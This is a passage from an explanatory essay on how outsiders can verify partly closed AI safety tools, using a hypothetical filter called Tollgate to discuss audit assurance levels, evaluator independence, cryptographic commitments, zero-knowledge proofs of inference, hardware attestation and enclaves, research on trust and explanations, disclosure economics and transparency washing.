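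Companies already share sensitive information in other settings. Before a merger, a "clean team" may study the other firm's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, along with on-site work, monitored laptops and secure computing environments. Unlike the companies in the Reuters report, they want those environments to stop a company from watching or influencing the tests.

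They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit could have missed. The costs are rough estimates they made themselves.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some confidential documents, key interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
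| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view inside systems, internal records, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced visits, checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

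Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the earliest audits at the first level, where auditors take a company's statements largely at face value. The review corrected one mistaken answer only because Anthropic investigated its own training and reported what it found, so a company determined to hide the problem might have succeeded.

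The levels would also help customers of smaller tools. If Tollgate's company advertised an "independent audit", a customer could ask whether the auditor had inspected the running filter or only read documents about it. Only an inspection would give much evidence of conformity. The auditor would also need to confirm that it had examined the same version that customers use. Brundage and colleagues expect this confirmation from the second level upwards.

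Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that could carry out these audits, so they have an interest in seeing the practice grow. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors of Enron and Wirecard missed huge frauds, and they warn against auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to show the danger of letting a company certify too much of its own work.

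Cotra accepts some redaction, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more than they do now, so their positions overlap. They differ mainly over whether auditing can start before there are clear standards to audit against. A financial auditor's short opinion is useful because accounting rules define a correct set of accounts. Brundage and colleagues agree that audits need meaningful standards, but they would develop those standards alongside the audits.

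Confidential auditing suits some claims better than others. Whether Tollgate runs the published method is a fairly definite question on which two competent inspectors would probably agree, so the public could reasonably rely on a short verdict. Cotra's case for publishing the evidence is stronger when the question is whether the remaining risk from a powerful model is acceptable, because the answer depends much more on judgement.

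### Who chooses the evaluator

An evaluator is a weaker check on a company that can replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. A company that dislikes one evaluator's terms or conclusions can look for a more accommodating one.

Anthropic says that evaluators should have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR meets part of this test. It took no payment for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and free model use. METR relies on the companies' access to do inspections like these, though it could survive without payment from any of them.

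In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to step aside.

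METR's record addresses some of this. It published a negative verdict in May 2026, and in November it told readers how much Anthropic had removed. But it has admitted softening its approach to preserve relationships, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens. Gyges is right that METR cannot compel Anthropic to do anything, but METR can still inform the public as long as Anthropic continues to give it access.

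Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. At the higher levels, someone other than the audited company would pay for the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about the claim in question, as financial auditors sometimes do.

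Evaluators have begun to set common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations founded in late 2025, has issued a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared minimum strengthens an evaluator's position in negotiations. If METR refuses a veto over its findings, for example, a company gains less by turning to another evaluator that insists on the same terms. This works only if most credible evaluators follow the standard, because otherwise a company can hire one that does not.

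AEF-1 also cannot require a company to accept an evaluation. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Brundage and colleagues would make refusal more expensive by having governments require audits before they buy AI systems, and by encouraging insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

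## Proving facts about a closed system without opening it

If Tollgate passes an audit in March and the company replaces the model in April, customers may never find out. Cryptography and specialised hardware let a company prove certain exact facts about a secret program, such as that it is the same program the auditor tested.

### The argument in *Accountable Algorithms*

*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and six other computer scientists and lawyers, made the original case for this approach. It argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an institution to account. People who read the code may not foresee what it will do with real data, and they cannot tell whether the institution ran it. Some will use it to cheat, as tax evaders would if they knew how the authorities choose which returns to audit.

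Kroll and colleagues wanted institutions to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they applied the same rule to everyone and fixed it before they knew whom it would affect. One of their examples was the US immigrant visa lottery. In 2011, the State Department cancelled the results because a faulty program had picked about 90% of the winners from people who applied in the first two days. Publishing the program might have exposed the fault, but applicants still could not have confirmed that officials ran that program with fairly chosen random numbers. Under the proposal, the department would commit to its program in advance, use random numbers that nobody involved could control, and give each applicant a proof that the program had produced their result.

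The article also acknowledged that an institution can apply a bad rule with perfect regularity. Someone still has to judge the rule.

### Fixing a version with a commitment

A commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes a file without revealing it. Tollgate's company would calculate

c = H(w, r)

and publish c. Here w stands for the weights, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function, a standard program that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same fingerprint under a modern hash function, so the company cannot later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to. An auditor who receives w and r in confidence can run H and compare the result with c.

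The random number keeps people from guessing the contents. Nobody could guess millions of weights, but a threshold has few possible values. If the company published a plain hash of Tollgate's threshold, an attacker could hash every value from 0.00 to 1.00 and find the match within 101 attempts.

The company should commit to everything that affects a verdict, including the code and the threshold. Otherwise it could keep the same weights, raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 and still match the commitment c. It should also publish every commitment in one dated list, because a company that prepared a hundred commitments in private could later produce whichever one suited it.

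A commitment alone supports none of the three claims about Tollgate. The company could commit to a file of random numbers, or commit to one model and run another. Nobody can detect a swap until someone links c to the running product.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can supply that link. It shows that the company knows some w and r that match c, and that the filter with those weights gives verdict y on request x. The customer already has c, x and y, and learns nothing else about w.

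To make the proof, the company's software expresses the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value. Checking each equation would take as long as running the model, so the proof relies on random tests that a wrong calculation will almost certainly fail. A simple example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's test from the 1970s for a claimed matrix product AB = C. The checker picks a random list of numbers, v, and tests whether

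A(Bv) = Cv

This takes far less work than calculating AB. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p, or one in two billion when p is about two billion.

Modern proof systems use related tests for the rest of the calculation, and add random masks so that the checker learns nothing about the weights from the numbers it sees. The software derives its random choices from a hash of what the company has already committed to, so the company can't prepare false values that would pass.

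People soon saw that this could be useful for partly open products. In 2023, Twitter published its recommendation algorithm but not the weights. Fortune (2023) reported that Daniel Kang, an academic in Illinois, asked how anyone could trust the algorithm and proposed checking it with zero-knowledge proofs. The obstacle was the amount of computing required. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, such proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than running the model itself, but researchers have been closing the gap over the past two years.

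Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that is one of the most capable systems so far. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, so it needs roughly nine seconds for 1,000 tokens.

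*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a second system, which proves more about each reply but does not hide the weights. The table compares the two.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | One with 400 billion parameters | Three with 30 to 33 billion |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Extra computing | About 72 to 94 times normal use | 41 to 50 times normal use |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
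| Time to check it | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 to 56 seconds on one core |
| What it covers | By default, one token | Every token, the random choices and where the reply stops |
| Secrecy of weights | Protected | Exposed after about 20,000 proofs |

The overhead figures are not directly comparable because each team measured against its own definition of normal use, but both put the cost of a proof at tens of times that of an answer. Solberg prices a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

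The difference in coverage matters for chatbots. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check how a model makes its random choices, and that it accepts a reply the provider cut short as a valid shorter reply. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Tollgate needs less coverage because it produces a single score and makes no random choices.

### What a proof leaves out

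Both systems prove statements about whole-number arithmetic, while most models run on floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at each step, so the order of the calculations can change the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models may answer the same prompt differently even when the randomness setting is zero.

A company therefore has to build a whole-number version of its model, and the two versions will sometimes disagree. In tests of one model, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 81.8%, against the original's 83.2%. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a proof about the whole-number version is not about the model customers use, and that an honest provider may be unable to produce a proof when the two disagree.

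If Tollgate's usual version scored a request at 0.701 and its whole-number version scored it at 0.699, the customer's request would be blocked, but the customer would also receive a proof that it should have passed. The company could avoid this by selling the whole-number version and having the auditor test it. Customers would lose some accuracy, but the proof would apply to the product they bought.

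The gap between a published method and a product also appears in FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that FlashProve exists as a paper, as a protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and as running code. Anthropic does not promise that all three match. The machine-checked proofs cover a slow reference checker that Anthropic wrote, and the fast checker agreed with it on every test. Nobody has formally verified the prover, the program that generates FlashProve's proofs. A faulty checker could accept a false proof, while a faulty prover could leak the weights.

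Leaks also limit how many times a company can use one commitment. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to prepare a commitment for Llama 4 Maverick, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. A customer making a million requests a day would use it up in 16 days, and the company would then have to show that its next commitment contained the same weights.

### Proving only a sample

A company can reduce the cost by proving only some of its answers. Suppose that running Tollgate's model on a million requests costs $100. At 72 times the normal cost, proofs for all of them would cost $7,200, but proofs for a random 1% would cost $72. The customer must choose the sample after the signed verdicts arrive, so that the company cannot use the right model only where it expects a check. If the company had used a cheaper model for one request in a thousand, the chance that 10,000 random checks would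 catch it at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

A customer should count a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise the company could claim a technical fault whenever the sample included a request it had mishandled.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) check samples from a single calculation. The provider commits to a record of its intermediate steps and then opens randomly chosen parts of it. In a test on a language model with seven billion parameters, this was much faster than a full proof, which takes minutes. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) use techniques designed to keep users' data private, which also need less computation but give a weaker guarantee.

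Sampling is better at catching widespread cheating than small changes. Song's system works with ordinary floating-point models, but at its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. The default is enough to catch a provider that sends whole requests to a cheaper model, but it would protect Tollgate's customers poorly if the company altered only the final comparison with the threshold.

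### Attestation and Apple's public log

Attestation is much cheaper because it relies on trusted hardware to report which software is running. It works in four steps:

1. The chip's maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When a server starts, the chip hashes each layer of software.
3. A customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes.
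4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of versions it accepts.

The fresh number stops a dishonest company from replaying an old signature after it has changed the software.

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding to run on a phone. Before a phone sends anything, it checks that the server's software appears in a public log, which Apple can add to but cannot secretly edit. Apple promised to publish the software for every production version within 90 days of its entry in the log, and it pays researchers who find serious flaws. If Apple replaced the software without announcing it, either the new version would appear in the log or phones would refuse to use the server.

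Apple wants to show that its servers do not keep or expose users' data, and researchers can investigate this by studying the logged software, much of which is available only in compiled form. Tollgate's company could keep a similar log of hashes without releasing its software. Customers would then know whether the company had changed the software, but they would depend on an auditor to tell them what it did.

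Companies also have their own reasons to build such systems. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic's summary of a report with the security company Pattern Labs, describes servers that can decrypt data only after passing a check that they are trustworthy. Anthropic wants this partly to protect its model weights. A company that has already installed such hardware to prevent theft would need less new equipment to show auditors which software it runs.

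### A test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. An auditor can use one to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to its developer, and only the result that both sides agreed to release leaves the enclave.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an early trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. The trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

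A researcher first wrote the test using mock versions of the model and data. Both organisations read the code, approved it and checked the enclave's attestation. Each then sent its real files through an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the test, returned the results to the researcher and shut down, deleting what remained.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving files and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the test, even though everybody was already on the same call. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the protected hardware at less than 5%, so getting the parties to agree is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

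The trial also did not keep the model's architecture secret from the researcher. A company that reads the test program before approving it may learn what the auditor is looking for, even though it never sees the questions. Larger tests would need many chips, and the timing of communication between them could reveal information.

### Whether to trust the hardware

Enclaves and attestation depend on chip manufacturers. Song writes that attestation moves trust to the manufacturer's root keys, its built-in software and its resistance to indirect leaks. Attestation also works only on certain chips, so it does not help with models that run on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

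A more serious problem is that the company being examined may own the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and used the Intel keys to forge attestations. The manufacturers replied that their products were not designed to withstand physical attacks.

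An auditor running a test on an AI company's own servers cannot assume that hackers are a bigger worry than somebody attaching wires to the memory, as a bank renting space in a distant data centre reasonably can. Running the test in a third party's data centre helps, but the auditor then has to trust that third party, and enclaves were supposed to remove the need for that trust.

Anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof without trusting the machine that made it, whereas attestation requires that trust. Attestation may be enough for a filter that protects a shop's chatbot, where the company would save little by cheating. The extra cost of proofs is easier to justify for a rule on powerful models with billions of dollars at stake.

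### From the audit to the customer

The techniques are most useful together. Suppose that on Monday the company publishes a commitment c to version 12 of Tollgate. On Tuesday, an auditor tests that version in an enclave with 5,000 secret questions. The enclave confirms that the weights, code and threshold match c, runs the test, and releases a signed statement with c and the error rates. On Thursday, a customer sends a request and receives a verdict with a proof or an attestation. The customer's software accepts the verdict only if the proof or attestation refers to the same c as the audit.

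The proof would expose the secret night shift and the translation step. A verdict that a person had changed would not match the proof. A verdict on a translated request would not match either, because the customer would be checking the proof against the original request. An attestation might miss the night shift if the reviewers changed verdicts after those verdicts left the attested server.

| Technique | Soundness | Conformity | Performance |
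|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No support | None by itself | None by itself |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No support | Supports the steps that run on each request, but not the training recipe | Shows that audited figures belong to the version that answered |
| Attestation | No support | Some, if an auditor has compared the software with the paper | The same, if the hardware is trustworthy |
| Enclave test | No support | Little, unless the test examines the code | Direct support, for the questions tested |

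None of this improves the audit itself. If all 5,000 questions were in English, a customer in Nairobi would have strong evidence that the server was running the audited filter, but the filter would still be untested in Swahili.

Frequent updates cause another difficulty. If attackers find a new trick on Friday, the company can release version 13 the same day, but that version will have a different commitment and no audit. Customers must then choose between an audited filter with a known flaw and a repaired one that no outsider has checked. An auditor could shorten the delay by automatically running a standard test on every new version.

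### Audrey Tang's proposal

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a similar combination in 2026 for safety cases, the documents in which a developer argues that a model is safe to release. Even if an outside inspector uses open-source tools, the public cannot confirm that the inspector tested the model now on sale or published the complete transcript. Tang compares this with operating systems, whose makers keep much of the code closed but can give every component a hash, so that two people can tell whether they have the same version.

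Tang wants developers to do three things:

- publish a hash of each deployed version as part of its name, and run the model so that others could later repeat its answers exactly
- carry out the safety tests in a secure enclave that keeps an unalterable record, with full transcripts
- place the tested model in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are at least as capable in every dangerous area

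Until the release, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model had produced particular answers.

Part of the argument comes from work on X (formerly Twitter), where SpaceXAI invited Tang to help publish the "For You" recommendation engine. Tang observed that releasing the weights alone could help fraudsters and still would not show which system was choosing users' posts. Kang had raised the reverse problem in 2023, when the method was public but the weights were not. In both cases, users could not check whether what the company had published matched what it was running.

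The demand for repeatable answers will be hard to meet while ordinary systems give varying results, though developers could fix this by making the systems somewhat slower. Escrow reveals deception only after the model has become obsolete, but the prospect of exposure may still deter a company from faking its tests. Releasing a filter like Tollgate later could also be dangerous, because its successors may share its blind spots.

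### Properties that nobody can compute

A company can prove that a particular program ran on particular data, but many claims about safety tools do not have that form. No available program can decide perfectly which requests would help someone make chemical weapons. Tollgate's company can prove that the committed version blocked 950 of 1,000 requests that an auditor had labelled as forbidden, but not that the labels were right or that the 1,000 requests resemble what attackers will try next month.

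Proving that something did not happen is also hard. Constantin reports that Anthropic sees provable inference as a way for regulators to check that a provider's chips are serving approved models. A proof for each reply would help with the replies the regulator sees, but to rule out an unapproved model on other chips, the regulator would also need a reliable count of the provider's chips and an account of what each one was doing.

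Kroll and colleagues expected designers and public authorities to settle such questions together before anyone wrote the software. For Tollgate, that would mean agreeing on what counts as a forbidden request, who labels the examples and which languages the test must cover.

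## When partial openness deserves trust

Few of Tollgate's customers will rebuild the filter or check a cryptographic proof. A school that uses Tollgate to filter its pupils' chatbot has to decide how much to trust the company based on a published paper, a few error rates and whatever outside inspectors have reported.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Customers can trust a company whether or not it is trustworthy. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should try to trust only those who deserve it, rather than treat more trust as an aim in itself. For example, the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernie Madoff trusted too much.

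*Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) names three qualities that people need to judge: honesty, competence and reliability. Tollgate's paper is fairly good evidence of competence, because weak engineers would struggle to write it. It is poorer evidence of honesty, because a company could publish the same paper and ship a cheaper product than the one it describes. People can judge reliability only over a series of updates and incidents.

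O'Neill thinks transparency alone does not help people judge these qualities. It puts material in the public domain, where many readers can't find, understand or assess it. She wants institutions to communicate instead. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, similarly ask who will read a company's disclosures and what decisions those readers face. A bank choosing a filter needs error rates at the threshold it will use. A chemistry teacher whose question Tollgate has blocked needs a reason and a way to appeal, and would get neither from the pseudocode.

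Bommasani and colleagues list public trust among the benefits of greater transparency. By O'Neill's standard, trust is a benefit only if it goes to companies that deserve it. According to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary prepared for a British review of university research, she also believes that heavy rules enforcing openness can undermine trust, and that people need particular reasons for suspicion rather than a generally suspicious attitude. Tollgate's customers have a particular reason for caution, because the company profits from their confidence and controls most of the evidence.

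### Merton's norms and Boyle's readers

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton described four of the standards scientists use to decide whom to believe. Under the norm he called "communism", findings belong to the whole scientific community because scientists produce them together. A discoverer can claim recognition but not ownership, and secrecy violates the norm. Merton recognised that the norm conflicts with treating technology as private property, and cited an American court ruling that inventors may withhold their inventions from the public.

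Merton also thought that scientists rarely cheated because other experts could test their results, and he doubted that they were unusually honest. He believed experts were more tempted to abuse their authority when they answered to lay people instead of their peers. Later scandals suggest he was too optimistic about science, but his warning applies well to compliance tools. Courts and school districts buy them, and few judges or head teachers can assess the statistics.

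Tollgate's paper publishes the method but withholds the test data, so it only partly follows the norm of openness. Scientists have not always followed that norm either. Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied Moon rocks from the Apollo missions and found that they defended secrecy as well as openness.

An older standard comes from Robert Boyle, who around 1660 used an air-pump to remove air from a glass globe. As Shapin and Schaffer (1985) explain in *Seeing and Believing*, Boyle held that an experiment seen by only one person could not establish a fact. He needed more witnesses, but few people could visit the pump. His solution was to write reports so detailed that readers could picture the experiment, which Shapin's *Pump and Circumstance* calls "virtual witnessing". Boyle also described experiments that had failed, which made his reports of successful ones easier to believe.

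A paper on a closed tool can partly meet Boyle's standard. Without releasing any code, Tollgate's company could describe how its staff collected the test requests, who labelled them, which labels they disputed and what kinds of request got past the filter. Readers could then witness the company's experiment from a distance, but they still couldn't examine the filter it sells.

Boyle faced a similar difficulty because his results depended on his air pump being airtight enough, and his critic Thomas Hobbes argued that the globe was always full. Boyle explained at length how he had sealed the pump, and included a recipe for mending cracks with quicklime, cheese scrapings and water. He left out the recipe for the cement around the lid, but this may have mattered little because apothecaries of the time knew such mixtures. Whether a missing detail matters depends on what readers already know and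 on how much of the result rests on it.

Companies have long published some of their science and kept the rest secret, as defenders of closed tools can point out. In 1908, William Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery, published what became the t-test, now a standard way to draw conclusions from small samples. He signed the paper "Student" because Guinness did not want to reveal its methods to competitors. Statisticians could check the mathematics without seeing the brewery, so they lost little. A learned filter has no comparable proof to check, so readers have to rely on experiments with data that the company withholds. This history justifies publishing a method alone, but it gives customers no reason to trust a product because they trust its method.

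### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that buyers can learn from what a seller does not disclose. Suppose three companies sell filters that catch 95%, 80% and 50% of forbidden requests. Customers know the three rates but not which company has which. They will pay $1,000 a year for each percentage point of forbidden requests they expect a filter to catch.

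If no company publishes its rate, customers expect the average of 75% and pay $75,000 for any of the filters. The best company can raise its price to $95,000 by publishing its 95% rate. Customers then know that the other two filters average 65%, so their price falls to $65,000. The middle company can now gain $15,000 by publishing its 80% rate. That leaves only the worst company silent, and customers can infer that it is hiding the lowest rate.

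The argument that a company hiding its results must have bad ones depends on several conditions that often do not hold for safety tools.

Publishing has to be cheap enough that companies with decent filters do it too. Suppose it costs $18,000 in staff time, legal review and help to attackers. The best company still publishes, because it keeps $77,000 after that cost, more than the $65,000 a filter sells for when its company stays silent. The middle company would keep only $62,000, so it stays silent. Customers then can't tell whether a silent company has a decent filter or a bad one.

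Customers must also be able to trust the figures. If the worst company can falsely advertise 95% without being caught, customers can't use the figure to tell the filters apart, and all three sell for $75,000 again. An outside test or a credible penalty for lying can make the figure reliable. Customers must also know that the company has the information, because a company that has never tested its filter in Swahili has no Swahili result to disclose.

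People often ignore silence even when it is a reliable warning. Film studios sometimes withhold a film from critics until it opens, usually because the film is poor. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo examined 1,303 films and found that those withheld from critics earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office than other films of similar quality. Many cinemagoers evidently did not treat the missing reviews as bad news.

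### Why a good policy may stay secret

Another weakness of the argument came up in an online discussion of Anthropic's policy for staff who report breaches of its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, could not see why the company would keep the details private unless they would look weak. An Anthropic employee replied that reviewing internal documents for release takes time, that critics may seize on a misreading, and that publishing a policy matters less than following it.

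Stein-Perlman then mostly withdrew the suggestion that keeping a policy secret is strong evidence that it is bad. He concluded that companies get too little credit for sharing good policies and risk too much from hostile readings, so keeping them private is often the right choice. Another participant thought the harm from such readings was trivial.

The disagreement matters because the inference depends on how often companies with good policies keep them secret. Suppose that 30% of policies are bad and that companies hide 95% of the bad ones. If they hide only 10% of the good ones, a secret policy is probably bad:

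(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10) ≈ 0.80

If they hide 70% of the good ones, secrecy is only slight evidence against a policy:

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70) ≈ 0.37

Stein-Perlman proposed that companies show such policies to an outside auditor who would publish an opinion. Companies would then give up less by disclosing, and outsiders could believe the good news. A company that refused even that would have fewer innocent explanations for its secrecy. The same is true of a company that hides its overall error rate, since the figure is easy to publish and barely helps an attacker. Withholding a filter's weights, by contrast, is almost no evidence of its quality, because companies with good filters and companies with bad ones have the same security reasons to do so.

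### What experiments show about trust

Experiments suggest that openness can change people's trust in a program without improving their judgement of it. In 2025, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis combined results from 90 studies and found only a moderate positive correlation between how well a system explained itself and how much people trusted it.

The kind of openness affects how much people trust an algorithm. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen had people read about an algorithm used to refuse a visa or to flag suspected welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the person affected received an explanation. Explanations raised trust more than access did, though the effects differed between the two cases. A company that opens its code may therefore gain less public trust than one that keeps its code closed but explains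 its decisions well.

More information can also reduce trust. René Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course who graded one another's work, with a program adjusting the grades for bias. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they had read a short account of how the adjustment worked. When students also saw the raw grades and the calculation, the account no longer prevented this loss of trust.

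Neither of those experiments tested whether trust was deserved. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closer in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its figure, while others saw only the figure. Seeing the workings of a simple model helped people predict its output, but they followed its good advice no more closely and were worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Gagan Bansal and colleagues also found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

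An explanation can even lead people to trust a program that does not deserve it. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed law students explanations of a bail program that used defendants' race and gender. One explanation revealed this. Another closely matched the program's decisions but mentioned only acceptable factors, and it made participants almost ten times as likely to trust the program. Customers are in much the same position when they read a sound paper about a product that does not do what the paper describes.

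Explanations with no real content may also earn trust. In a study of 30 people using a nutrition app, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that such explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. The sample is too small to show that the two are equal, but the result is a reason for caution.

People do respond to quality when they can observe it. Ming Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that trust in a model depended on both the accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy people saw in practice. Customers can observe wrongful blocks because users complain about them. Missed weapons requests are much harder to notice, so a published catch rate may go unchallenged for years. None of these experiments involved professional buyers of safety tools, who may be more careful than volunteers.

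### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much AI companies disclose. Its latest edition, from December 2025, has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
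|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies for seven, researchers for six |

The changed indicators and the figures in the last column both make the fall from 2024 hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could include information that was not yet public. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024.

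But some of the decline is real. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven did worse in the second year. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude from such gaps that companies have a good deal of choice in how much they disclose. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high as those that also serve consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. That fits the signalling argument that sellers disclose when buyers reward them for it. Five of the largest developers, including Google and OpenAI, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

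A high score on the index is not evidence that a company's safeguards work. A company earns the same point for publishing a poor test result as for a good one, and the index does not test whether a product matches its documentation. Companies that release their weights scored higher on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released theirs and finished in the bottom half.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which it says cannot replace public disclosure. It draws on more than 150 documents and covers how 13 providers share information about usage, effects on society and incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). METR's redacted reports show that private disclosure can still give the public some grounds for trust.

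### Transparency washing

Transparency washing means publishing material that makes a company look more open to scrutiny than it is. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute used the term in a 2021 article, arguing that technology companies promote transparency to distract from deeper questions about their power. A company can engage in transparency washing without lying, by publishing a sound method and letting readers assume that somebody has checked the product.

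Outsiders can compare the impression a company creates with the evidence it provides, though they can rarely prove what it intended. The table shows two ways Tollgate's company might describe the same facts.

| Transparency washing | Honest selective disclosure |
|---|---|
| "Our open method has been independently verified." | "Two outside teams have rebuilt the method from our paper. No outsider has examined the product." |
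| "Tollgate blocks 95% of forbidden requests." | "Version 12 blocked 95% of forbidden requests in our own English-language test, at a threshold of 0.7." |
| "Tollgate performs strongly across all categories." | "Two categories fell below 80%. We are not naming them until we have fixed them." |
| "We have omitted some details for security." | "We have withheld the list of successful attacks. Our auditor has seen it." |

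The statements on the right reveal no code, weights or data, but readers can learn from them which claim the evidence supports, what is missing and who else has seen it. They are also easier to disprove. If version 12 turns out to have a threshold of 0.9, or the auditor never saw the list, a customer or regulator can use the false statement against the company.

Real disclosures often fall between the two, like Anthropic's footnote about details omitted for security. In the 2025 index, Anthropic's entry gave the same explanation for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary. Google was more specific on some of the 30 indicators where it withheld information. For example, it said that exact computing figures could help both competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. Outsiders can at least argue with a specific reason, even though it may not be true.

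A customer can learn more by asking about something the published material omits, such as how many forbidden requests Tollgate catches in Swahili. A company with honest reasons for secrecy can give a figure, let an auditor answer, or admit that it has never measured this.
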